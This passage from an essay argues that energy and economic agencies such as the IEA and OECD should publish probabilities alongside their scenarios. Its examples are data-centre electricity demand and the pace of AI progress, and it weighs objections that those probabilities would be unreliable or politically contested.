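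Officials also describe probabilities without giving numbers. The IEA wrote that bottlenecks were "reducing the likelihood" of its faster near-term scenarios, but didn't give the likelihood before or after. Scarpetta described the risks to growth as "tilted to the downside". If the OECD thought its downside scenario had a 20% chance and its main forecast an 80% chance, average growth in 2027 across the two would be 3.16%. If the downside scenario had a 40% chance, the average would be 3.02%. The phrase fits both cases, so nobody will be able to check afterwards whether it was right.

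Assigning probabilities to the IEA's four data-centre cases is difficult because they aren't mutually exclusive. Fast adoption and better efficiency can happen together, and to some extent they have, so the probabilities needn't add up to 100%. The agency could instead give probabilities for ranges of consumption. For instance, it might give a 10% chance of consumption below 700 TWh in 2035, 35% between 700 and 1,200, 35% between 1,200 and 1,700, and 20% above that. Readers would then see that the agency thought there was a 30% chance of consumption falling outside its own range of 700 to 1,700 TWh, which they can't learn from a set of four named cases.

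Practitioners of the Shell method object that people stop preparing for a scenario once it is labelled 10% likely. That may be true of some readers, but the IEA gave no probabilities, and much of the coverage still focused on its base case of 945 TWh rather than its outer cases. The practitioners' other objection, that the probabilities would be unreliable, is stronger. Tetlock found that working through scenarios can inflate the probabilities people give them, so an agency would do better to ask its experts for probabilities before they start writing the scenarios, and to check that the total doesn't exceed 100%.

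Probabilities are much less useful for some scenarios than for others. Almost all the governments that read the OECD's paper have no control over how quickly algorithms improve, so a probability helps them prepare. But whether the world reaches net zero depends on what those same governments decide. If the IEA gave its net-zero pathway a 3% chance, an energy minister could cite the figure as a reason not to try, which would lower the chance further. A minister choosing a policy needs to know its consequences, not how likely it is to be chosen. So for energy policy, the useful probabilities are those within each scenario, such as the range of warming to expect if no new laws pass.

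During the dispute over Current Policies, the United States threatened to leave the IEA over which scenarios it published. If scenarios also had official probabilities, member governments could fight over those too, and agency staff would have good reason to choose numbers that offended nobody.

Outsiders could supply the probabilities instead. In the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 between 5% and 20%. The OECD could print such a range beside its four paths without choosing a figure of its own. A government that had planned only for steady progress would then see how many experts thought that was a mistake.
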